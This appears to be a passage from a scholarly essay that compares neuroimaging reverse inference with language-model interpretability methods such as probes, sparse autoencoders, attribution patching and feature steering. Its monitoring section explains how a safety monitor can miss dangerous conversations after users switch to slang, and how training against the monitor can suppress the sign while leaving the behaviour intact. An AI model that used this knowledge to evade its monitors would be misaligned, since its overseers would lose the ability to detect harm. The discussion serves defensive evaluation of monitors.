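Abstract descriptions can also be informative. Klein's other example is a subroutine that computes Fourier transforms, which separate a signal into frequencies. An image program uses it to find detail to discard, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. "Computes a Fourier transform" is true of the subroutine in both programs and determines its output for any input. "Copies an earlier word" also predicts particular outputs, unlike "sensorimotor integration", and may describe some of the pointer-like features that Hoang and colleagues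 studied.

Forward inference also depends on the vocabulary. The philosopher Roskies thinks critics have been too hard on reverse inference and have underestimated the problems with forward inference, according to UC Irvine's notice for her talk, *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025).

### Networks and circuits

Klein would keep specific functions but tie each one to a context:

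1. The function of region R in context C is F.
2. R is active in context C′.
3. C′ is a case of C.
4. So the function of R in C′ is F.

This argument is valid, unlike the one Poldrack criticised. By "context" Klein means the network of brain regions that R belongs to at the time. Glymour and Hanson (2016) also looked beyond single regions, to networks that might be more selective.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because imagers use tasks as a stand-in for networks and disagree about which tasks are alike. Kanwisher and colleagues treated recognising faces and recognising houses as separate processes, but Ishai and colleagues treated them as cases of one process, and so read the same difference in activity as a difference in how strongly that process was engaged.

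Klein suggests testing such groupings against the data. Lenartowicz and colleagues (2010) did this for four supposed components of cognitive control: selecting a response, inhibiting a response, switching tasks and holding information in working memory. They trained a classifier to tell the components apart using brain activity from published experiments. Most had fairly distinct patterns, but task switching was much harder to distinguish from the others, so it may not be a separate component.

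In a neural network, the counterpart of Klein's context is a circuit. Suppose a researcher uses patching to find the attention heads that choose "Mary" over "John" in sentences of one form. The patching supports the first premise. If the same heads are active on a newspaper article, concluding that they do the same job there still requires the third premise, but the researcher can check this by repeating the patch there. Circuits may also be more stable than their parts. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed.

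Several components together can be far more selective than any one of them. Suppose each of three features is active on 80% of contracts and 10% of other texts, a ratio of 8. If they vary independently within each group, all three are active on 51% of contracts and 0.1% of other texts, a ratio of 512. If they are copies of one another, the ratio is still 8. Parts of a real circuit depend on one another, so the gain will often be much smaller than in the independent case. Michael Anderson argued in *After Phrenology* (2014) that whole brain networks may also have several functions.

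However large the ratio becomes, it concerns the texts on which the components are active, not what later layers do with them.

### Patterns and probes

Nathan and Del Pinal (2017), in *The Future of Cognitive Neuroscience*, consider pattern decoding a more convincing reply to the charge that brain regions lack selectivity. Instead of asking whether a region is active, researchers ask which pattern of activity is present across many voxels, the small volumes that a scanner measures. They train a linear classifier on scans labelled by task:

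score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each x is the activity of one voxel. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is positive for one task and negative for the other. Researchers then test the classifier on held-out scans. Kamitani and Tong (2005), for example, trained a classifier on scans of people looking at stripes tilted one way or the other. They then showed both sets of stripes at once and asked people to attend to one. The classifier identified the attended set nearly 80% of the time. A linear probe on a language model works the same way.

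Del Pinal and Nathan (2017), in *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, say that reading patterns of activity avoids strong assumptions about what particular brain locations do. Researchers can also make the comparison within a single experiment, without using rates of activity from other studies. However, a classifier trained on one experiment may recognise only that experiment's task, so *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* decodes across many studies.

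A pattern can contain information that is hard to get from any single unit. Let s be 1 for legal text and −1 for other text, and let n be random noise that affects two units:

x₁ = s + 2n, x₂ = n, so s = x₁ − 2x₂

With enough noise, x₁ alone predicts s poorly and x₂ alone does not predict it at all, but together they determine s exactly. The classifier gives x₂ twice as much weight as x₁, although x₂ alone carries no information about legal text. Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* describes a case from Haufe and colleagues (2014) with the same proportions. Critics replied that such cases arise only when the signal is weak compared with the noise, and Weiskopf answers that imaging researchers often do not know how strong the signal is. A large weight is therefore not good evidence that a unit contains the information.

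Patterns can be as ambiguous as regions. Knops and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to tell leftward from rightward eye movements by activity in part of the parietal cortex, and it was right about 70% of the time. They then applied it, without retraining, to people doing arithmetic. It classified 61% of additions and 51% of subtractions as "right", and Knops and colleagues concluded that the region is involved in both eye movements and arithmetic. Weiskopf objects that nobody can tell whether the pattern indicates a rightward movement, some part of addition, or a more abstract operation that both require. The evidence is also weak, because a "right" classification multiplies the odds that someone is adding by only 1.2.

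Even the weights may not be repeatable. In a comparison of sparse classifiers that Weiskopf cites, one reached 85% accuracy, but the voxels it selected in different runs had an overlap of just under 0.6. Settings that raised the overlap to about 0.7 lowered the accuracy to about 65%.

### Functional and predictive reverse inference

Weiskopf's distinction between functional and predictive reverse inference explains why these gains in selectivity help with some claims and not others. Suppose neural process N₁ realises a cognitive process C, and another neural process, N₂, reliably occurs along with N₁, perhaps because N₁ causes N₂ or because something else causes both. Then N₁ and N₂ are equally good signs of C. A predictive reverse inference can use either, since it needs only a sign of C, but a functional one needs the process that realises C, which is N₁.

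In the network of three equations, b corresponds to N₁ and a to N₂, and u is their common cause. N₂ may be a whole brain network or a subtle pattern, and may be perfectly selective for C, without contributing to C. Weiskopf adds that good predictors can be poor targets for intervention. For example, companies use machine learning to find customers who are likely to leave, but in the case he cites, only half of the customers who responded well to marketing appeals were in that group.

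In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise a step from decoding to function that they call "the decoder's dictum": if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. In their sense, a representation carries information and has a role in the system because of that information. The argument for the dictum is that neurons probably read one another's signals through something like a weighted sum, as a linear classifier does, so whatever the classifier can extract should be available to the brain.

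They reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain does not use. Area V5/MT+ specialises in visual motion, and most of its cells encode the direction of movement, whereas fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+. Ranking the two areas by decodability would therefore wrongly suggest that V1 is the more specialised for motion.

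Failure to decode can also mislead. Single-neuron recordings in macaques show that certain regions strongly represent face identity, but a classifier could not decode identity from scans of those regions.

Ritchie and colleagues think decoded information is better evidence when it also predicts behaviour, but still not enough, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. They want the structure of the activity to predict behaviour in a psychologically plausible way. In some studies, for instance, people categorised a picture faster when the activity pattern it evoked lay further from the classifier's boundary.

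Some of this criticism applies only to scanners. A voxel averages over many neurons, and classifiers may exploit accidents of that averaging. Researchers who study neural networks avoid this problem because they record each activation separately, but their probes are just as likely to use any information that helps them predict. These researchers can also examine how later units use a layer's activations. A unit in the next layer often starts from a weighted sum of the current layer's activations, so it has access to the information a linear probe can find. Whether it uses that information depends on its weights. In the equation y = b, for example, the weight on a is zero.

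### Removing what a probe finds

A more powerful probe can make the evidence worse. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, compare the problem to "decoding from the retina". All the visual information that the brain has about an object passes through the eye, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could identify the object from retinal activity, but the retina does not recognise objects. The same holds for layers of a network. If h₂ depends on the input only through h₁, then for any property Y of the input,

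information about Y in h₂ ≤ information about Y in h₁

A probe with no limit on its complexity can find in an early layer anything present in a later one. If it detects legal text, the probe may be doing the recognising itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that probes without this limit can even memorise random labels. Using only linear probes reduces this risk, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that later layers mostly transform activations nonlinearly, so a linear probe can miss information the network can use.

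In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues tested whether decodable information matters to a network's task. They showed that models encode linguistic properties even when the task they were trained on does not need them. In one test, according to Ivanova and colleagues, Ravichander's team inserted a property at random into half the inputs of a synthetic dataset, and probes could still decode it.

Elazar and colleagues went further in *Amnesic Probing* by removing the information that a probe had found and measuring how the model's behaviour changed. For a linear probe with a direction w of length 1, the simplest kind of removal is

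h → h − (w·h)w

This leaves the activations with no component along w. Another probe may still find the information along a different direction, so a researcher can repeat the process until no linear probe does better than chance. For comparison, the researcher can remove the same number of random directions. Hu and colleagues report Elazar and colleagues' finding that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how important the information is to the model's behaviour.

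Removal has its own limits. Ivanova and colleagues note that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will hurt performance even if the layers that process it come much later. The directions removed may also carry other information that the model needs.

Later methods such as distributed alignment search look for patterns of activity that change the network's output when altered, instead of starting with what a probe can decode. However, they may find a dormant pathway, which the network doesn't normally use. Hu and colleagues still recommend selectively removing or changing decoded information to test whether later computations depend on it.

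### Dictionaries that could have been different

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is also a new vocabulary, but training, rather than a theorist, determines its terms. Anderson had similarly proposed revising psychology's categories according to brain activity across many tasks. McCaffrey and Machery (2016), in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*, reply that this treats the abstract products of a mathematical technique as if they were real psychological entities. A similar worry applies to autoencoders, since the network may not compute with the features they find.

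If every autoencoder found the same features, that would be some reason to think the features belonged to the network rather than to the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether features form a unique and complete list of units that cannot be divided further. They inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same layer. Some insertions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoders had been missing information.

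They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first to test whether those directions were themselves combinations. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Their example of coloured shapes shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Training rewards the autoencoder for keeping few features active, so it favours the nine-feature dictionary.

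This affects selectivity. If all nine combinations are equally common, the "blue" feature is active on every blue square and on two of the eight other combinations, so it is four times as likely to be active on a blue square as on another combination. The "blue square" feature is active only on blue squares, so its ratio is infinite. Yet both dictionaries describe the same activations, and the network may process colour and shape separately. Poldrack thought that experimenters could not control a region's selectivity. Here a researcher can increase a feature's selectivity by training a larger dictionary, without learning anything about which parts the network uses. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

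Dictionaries of the same size also differ from one training run to the next. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data and settings but different random starting points. Each had 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time, but few were close to this average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

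| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Reappear in | at least 95% of runs | at most 5% of runs |
| Average share of tokens on which active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Labels that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The stable features also mattered more for the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the autoencoder's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the unstable features' lower activity, but removing the stable features still worsened predictions much more.

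The unstable features were not just noise. Although the individual directions changed from run to run, together they occupied much the same subspace, meaning the set of all points that one can reach by combining them. Three directions at right angles show how this is possible. One dictionary might use

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another might use

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

Both sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space, even though no direction in the second set would count as a match for any in the first, since no similarity between them is above 0.67.

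If a feature is unstable, a claim about its subspace is safer than a claim about the feature itself. A researcher who found a feature for legal text in one autoencoder could train a few more and check whether it came back. If it did, that would show that the feature reflects a regularity in the layer's activations, but not that later layers use it, because all of the autoencoders learn from the same activations.

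### Monitoring a running model

A probe or feature can still be used purely as a sign. Weiskopf says that a neural signature of deception could be useful evidence in court even if it did not reflect how the brain implements the intention to deceive. Ritchie and colleagues mention devices that decode brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. The designers of these devices need not claim anything about what the activity represents. Similarly, developers who want a warning when a conversation with their language model turns to explosives need only a reliable indicator, because they are making only an engagement claim.

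The developers do need to know how often the indicator misses such conversations, how often it raises false alarms on others, and how common such conversations are, which determines what share of the alarms are false. Weiskopf reports that one classifier distinguished painful from painless heat with 93% accuracy in both directions. Among a million conversations of which 100 concerned explosives, a monitor that accurate would catch 93 and raise about 70,000 false alarms. It might still be useful for choosing which conversations to examine with a slower, more accurate check.

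The developers should measure these rates on data they did not use to choose the component or set its threshold. If they try thousands of features and keep the best, its score on the original texts will partly reflect luck. Dangerous conversations are rare, so the test may include few of them. A monitor that misses none of 100 dangerous test conversations could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

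New data from the same source cannot show what will happen when the source changes. Suppose a monitor for explosives actually responds to the names of chemicals.

| Where the monitor is used | Active on dangerous conversations | Active on other conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, as in the test | 90% | 2% | 45 |
| Chemistry homework | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| General chat, after dangerous users switch to slang | 20% | 2% | 10 |

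On chemistry homework, the alarm is almost no evidence of a dangerous request. After the switch to slang, it is still fairly strong evidence, but the monitor misses 80% of the conversations it was built to catch. In both cases, how often chemical names accompany dangerous requests has changed, while the model's internals have stayed the same.

Further training can break the correlation between N₂, the sign, and N₁, the process developers want to detect. If developers penalise the model whenever the monitor is active, training may weaken N₂ but leave N₁ unchanged. After any such training, they would have to measure the error rates again, using conversations identified without the monitor.

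Knowing a component's function can help predict when a monitor will fail. Weiskopf notes that a functional reverse inference includes a reason why the activity is a reliable sign. If a model cannot give instructions for explosives without a certain component, that component will be active whenever the model gives them, even if the user switches to slang. Developers would have to intervene on the component to establish that dependence, and look for backup components that could do the same work without being monitored. The component may also serve harmless purposes, so they would still need to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms.

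## Is reverse inference still needed to find hypotheses?

Reverse inference can help people choose what to test, even if it is unreliable. It only has to suggest components and explanations that survive testing more often than random ones would. Someone has to notice that the legal feature is active on contracts before a researcher can ablate it, and developers have to choose a component to monitor before they can measure how often the monitor fails.

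### Reasons to suspect

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word "abduction" for reasoning from a fact to a possible explanation of it. Calzavarini and Cevolani apply his schema to brain imaging:

1. A researcher observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

This has the same invalid form as the argument Poldrack criticised, but it concludes only that A is worth suspecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example from astronomy. In the nineteenth century, Adams and Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet to explain the irregular orbit of Uranus. The orbit did not prove that the planet existed, but astronomers found Neptune soon afterwards.

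Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish two uses of reverse inference. A weak reverse inference suggests a hypothesis worth testing, which may be familiar or may introduce a new concept. A strong reverse inference justifies accepting a hypothesis as the best available explanation of the activity. The claim that the dorsal anterior cingulate is selective for pain was a strong reverse inference. They complain that the debate has almost entirely ignored weak inferences, although they are common in imaging studies.

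One of their examples is a 2020 study by Xenophontos and colleagues of people with unusual numbers of sex chromosomes. The team used scans of 301 people to map where additional chromosomes went with a thicker or thinner cortex. They compared this map with NeuroSynth's maps for 50 psychological topics and kept every topic whose map correlated with theirs, positively or negatively, at a strength of at least 0.1. The thicker regions matched emotion, pain and inhibition, while the thinner ones matched vision, movement, arithmetic and attention. The team suggested that these regions might underlie the emotional and attentional difficulties common in such conditions, and called for further imaging to check.

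A correlation of 0.1 means that one map accounts for only 1% of the variation in the other, which is a poor reason to accept any conclusion about what the regions do. Using the correlation to choose which hypotheses to test is more defensible, because a wrong topic on the list wastes only the follow-up study that rules it out. In a neural network, that study may take seconds. Calzavarini and Cevolani admit that the two uses can't be sharply separated, since judging which hypotheses deserve a test already involves judging how plausible they are.

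### Inference to the best explanation

Strong reverse inference also has defenders. Coraci, Douven and Cevolani (2024), in *Inference to the best neuroscientific explanation*, treat it as a case of inference to the best explanation. The textbook form of this rule is to infer that the best of a set of candidate explanations for some evidence is true. Coraci and colleagues argue that classifying reverse inference this way is not enough to defend it, because some inferences to the best explanation are much better than others. Researchers have to judge each case by the qualities that make such an inference good.

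Philosophers usually cite simplicity, generality and coherence with well-established theories as what makes one explanation better than another, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy none of these is well understood. If a feature is active on contracts and court rulings, "It responds to legal language" is a simpler explanation than "It responds to numbered clauses in contracts and Latin phrases in rulings". It is also more general, because it covers statutes too, and it coheres with earlier work in which Bricken and colleagues found features for legal language.

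Defenders of the rule also think that one hypothesis can explain the evidence better than another even when both make the same predictions and so have equal likelihoods. For example, the hypotheses that later layers use a feature and that they ignore it predict the same activations, but someone might prefer the first because it also explains why training produced the feature. This advantage is small, because Heap and colleagues found features with good labels even in networks that had learned nothing, and an ablation would give better evidence with very little work.

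The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the rule may select "the best of a bad lot". The rule is reliable only if the best explanation people have thought of is usually better than all those they haven't. Yarkoni raised this kind of objection when he complained that Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared pain with only three rivals. In the legal example, both explanations are wrong if the feature responds to any text that sets out obligations, including insurance brochures and gym rules.

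*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* summarises three replies to the objection. Peter Lipton argued that people can always turn a comparison between explanations into an absolute judgement of each one. He also argued that anyone able to pick the best hypothesis from a list must generally be disposed to have put the true one there. Jonah Schupbach argued that a form of inference is not at fault when people apply it to poor hypotheses, just as arithmetic is not at fault when someone adds up the wrong figures. *There are No Bad Lots* (2024) instead refines the rule so that such cases no longer refute it.

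Schupbach may be right about the rule of inference to the best explanation, but his reply does not help a researcher whose list of candidate explanations omits the true one. Such a list does less harm in weak reverse inference, because researchers don't accept the best candidate until it has passed a test. An intervention can show that every explanation on the list is false, but it can't supply the true one.

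### The cost of testing everything

Researchers who can intervene freely might seem to need no list at all. They could steer every feature and keep the ones with interesting effects. For an autoencoder with 65,536 features, 6 prompts and 10 steering strengths, this would take

65,536 × 6 × 10 = 3,932,160 runs

At one run per second, that is about 45 days on one machine or an hour on a thousand, so a well-funded laboratory could do it for one layer. It could not do the same for combinations of features, even if it steered all the features in a combination at the same strength:

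| Features steered together | Combinations | Runs | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65,536 | 3.9 million | 1.1 hours |
| Two | 2.1 billion | 129 billion | 4 years |
| Three | 47 trillion | 2.8 quadrillion | 89,000 years |

Combinations can matter, as with the three features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed together. Someone also has to interpret the results. Joshi and colleagues note that gathering evidence from interventions requires many experiments and human judgement of the outputs, and they think this burden encouraged the use of unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders.

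Six prompts would also be too few for ablation. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, and the prompts contain 120 tokens, there is roughly an 89% chance that the feature is inactive on all of them. Setting it to zero would then change nothing. The researcher can avoid this by recording activations first and ablating the feature only on texts where it is active, which requires no inference about its function.

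Steering a feature can work even on prompts where the feature was inactive. But the researcher needs some idea of what the feature does to choose prompts that would show its effect, and the feature's activations are an obvious source of ideas.

### Estimating effects from gradients

A cheaper alternative is to estimate the effect of every patch without performing it. Let M be the output of interest, such as the logit of "Licensee", and let a patch change a component's activation from a to a + δ. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares two quantities:

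true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = g · δ

Here g is the gradient of M, the rate at which M changes with each number in a. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all components. One run on each of two prompts and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of patching any component from one prompt into the other. Researchers call this attribution patching.

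The estimate is accurate only if M keeps changing at the same rate throughout the patch. For example, let M(a) = 4a − a², and let the patch change a from 0 to 3. The slope at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 12, but the true effect is 12 − 9 = 3. *When Attribution Patching Lies* separates the error into a quadratic term, which one more calculation can estimate, and a smaller cubic remainder. Here the quadratic term, −9, is the whole error.

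Larger mistakes can occur where a small change has no effect but a big one does. An attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens according to a score for each. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a finding by Kramár and colleagues (2024) that attribution patching misses effects when attention is saturated, with nearly all of it going to some tokens and almost none to others. If a token receives 0.1% of a head's attention, raising its score by 6.9 increases its share to about 50%, but the gradient at the starting point predicts an increase to only 0.8%. A component that redirects the head in this way could have a large effect and still rank near the bottom under attribution patching.

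Backup components cause another problem. Suppose M is a + b, capped at 1, and a and b are both 1. A small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Ablating either also has no effect, but ablating both reduces M from 1 to 0. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) lists several ways to improve the estimates, such as adding up gradients along the path from a to a + δ. It cautions that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee that a circuit built from those components is faithful to the network.

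Despite these errors, gradients can predict the effect of steering much better than activations do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a gradient-based score with a coefficient of the kind used to discover features from activations. In 380 tests of directions with the largest coefficients, the gradient had the right sign every time. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect. It also had the wrong sign in 50%, 43%, 21% and 40% of tests in the four groups, so a researcher who used it to promote an answer would often have suppressed that answer.

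The test was favourable to gradients because it reversed the sign of the effect in one steering direction and then averaged it with the effect in the other, which cancels any quadratic error. In the earlier example, adding 3 to a changes M by 3, while subtracting 3 changes it by −21. The averaged effect is (3 + 21) ÷ 2 = 12, which matches the gradient's estimate even though neither change had an effect of that size.

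### From activations to steering

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used activations to choose features for steering. They wanted to know how a chat model represents its default assistant, the personas it adopts and the characters in its stories. They collected 42,500 samples from Gemma-3-4B-IT, in which the model answered as itself, played one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story. In three of the model's 34 layers, they recorded autoencoder features at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I". They kept a feature if it was

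- active in at least 40% of samples at one of the tokens between turns, or at least 60% at "you" or "I";
- not spread almost evenly across the assistant, the four personas and the stories;
- still active in at least 40% of samples after they reworded the instructions, for example from "You are" to "Respond as" (they applied this only to the tokens between turns).

They then steered the features in both directions at twice their highest recorded activation. They used 12 prompts, four for each kind of speaker, and generated three answers per prompt in each direction. A language model compared these 72 answers with unsteered ones and described any consistent change. The answers formed six groups of 12, one for each combination of speaker and direction. A feature passed if, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 answers showed its effect. The researchers checked the model's descriptions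 and labelled each feature by its effect on the text, not by what activated it.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active at the chosen tokens | 11,755 | 31,357 | 26,364 |
| Passed the activation filters and the steering test | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Share that passed | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Random directions that passed the steering test | 36 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

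The second row combines both stages, so it does not show how many features failed the steering test. Steering all 69,476 active features would have required about 5 million answers, compared with about 38,000 for the 529 that passed.

The random directions show that passing the test is weak evidence that a feature has a special role. The kind of effect is better evidence. At layer 9, a quarter of the features that passed made the text more vivid and literary, and none of the 36 random directions did. Fifteen of the 529 features made the model behave more like an assistant, and no random direction did. But these features were so rare that the second comparison is little evidence of a difference at the later layers. If random directions made the model more like an assistant as often as the features did, the chance of seeing none that did so would be 6% at layer 9, 51% at layer 17 and 81% at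 layer 22.

Steering in both directions revealed effects that adding the features would not have shown. Of the 92 features that made the text more literary when added, 11 brought out assistant-like behaviour when subtracted. Nine of these 11 had less than 1% of their average activity in the assistant setting. A search limited to features active when the model speaks as an assistant would probably have missed them. Danilov and colleagues found them because their samples included stories and role-play.

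One of the 11, feature 133 in layer 9, was active in only 4.3% of assistant samples but in every story. Adding it gave characters more depth and mannerisms, while subtracting it made the model sound like an assistant trying to portray a character. The researchers proposed a new concept, "Immersive Simulation Mode", for the state that this feature and others help to produce. Proposing it was weak reverse inference of the creative kind, though it also drew on steering results.

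They then used the feature's activity to find out when the default assistant might enter this state. It was active most often when users expressed stress (23% of samples) or anger (16%). In samples where it was active, the assistant sometimes adopted a theatrical tone and wrote stage directions. Subtracting the feature moved the assistant back towards its usual manner.

However, whether a feature looks inactive depends on the samples. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B was never active in single-turn assistant samples, but in longer emotional conversations it was as active by the fourth turn as it was in role-play. Even then, its activity did not reliably indicate theatrical behaviour, since in three of the 12 conversations Llama repeated safety refusals instead.

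Danilov and colleagues did not rely on ablation, for two reasons. An autoencoder may split one representation among several features, so ablating one leaves the others in place. The model can also recover the same information from another token. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had associated with it.

But an ablation may also have no effect because the model does not normally depend on the feature, and strong steering cannot rule that out. The researchers say that the features behind Immersive Simulation Mode may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Ablating a group of related features at every token would better test whether the model needs them.

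### What a shortlist leaves out

Weak reverse inference can suggest false hypotheses, but this is easy to defend because later tests can eliminate them. However, testing the shortlist cannot identify components left off it. Suppose 100 of a layer's 10,000 features affect legal prose. A researcher shortlists the 200 features that are most active on contracts, and 40 of these turn out to affect legal prose. One in five is a very good result compared with one in a hundred for the whole layer. Yet the shortlist has missed 60 of the 100 features, and testing the 200 will not reveal this.

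The missing components may include features that promote words unrelated to what activates them, neurons that encode the absence of a concept, and features that matter only in combination. Danilov and colleagues also discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, even though such a feature could affect everything the model writes.

These omissions do not undermine the finding that subtracting feature 133 makes characters sound like an assistant. They matter more for claims about whole populations of features, such as the study's main conclusion that personas keep a core of assistant features that story characters lack. The researchers reproduced this conclusion in Llama, but they used the same filters, which could have omitted the same kinds of feature. Steering a random sample of the rejected features would help estimate how many relevant ones were missed. In the imaginary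 layer, a sample of 500 from the 9,800 rejected features would contain about three that affect legal prose, so the researcher could estimate that the shortlist had missed about 60, though with a wide margin of error.

Another remedy is to rank features by their effect on the output, using gradients or the output score that Arad and colleagues proposed for choosing features to steer. Such a ranking misses different components:

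| Component | Shortlist by activity on contracts | Ranking by effect on legal words |
|---|---|---|
| Active on contracts, but later layers ignore it | Included | Left out |
| Promotes legal words, but is active on other text | Left out | Included |
| Active on contracts, but a backup hides its effect | Included | Left out |
| Never active, but promotes legal words when steered | Left out | Included |

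The last row is an advantage for someone who wants to control the model and a disadvantage for someone who wants to know how it normally works. The second and third rows are reasons to use both methods.

A ranking by effect also requires an output that researchers can measure automatically. A theatrical manner is harder to measure this way than the probability of "Licensee". Danilov and colleagues built a measure that might work. They ran 40 neutral prompts with and without an instruction to play a persona, averaged the model's activations in each condition, and took the difference as a direction from assistant to persona. They measured how far steering moved the model along this direction, but only for features they had already selected. Gradients of the same measure could give a rough ranking of all the features in a layer, including those never active in the samples.

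The idea for this measure came from earlier research on a similar direction, not from looking at what activates any feature. Researchers can therefore do much of the search without reverse inference when they know in advance which behaviour interests them and how to measure it. If they start with an unexplained feature and don't know which behaviour to measure, looking at what activates it is still the easiest way to find hypotheses.
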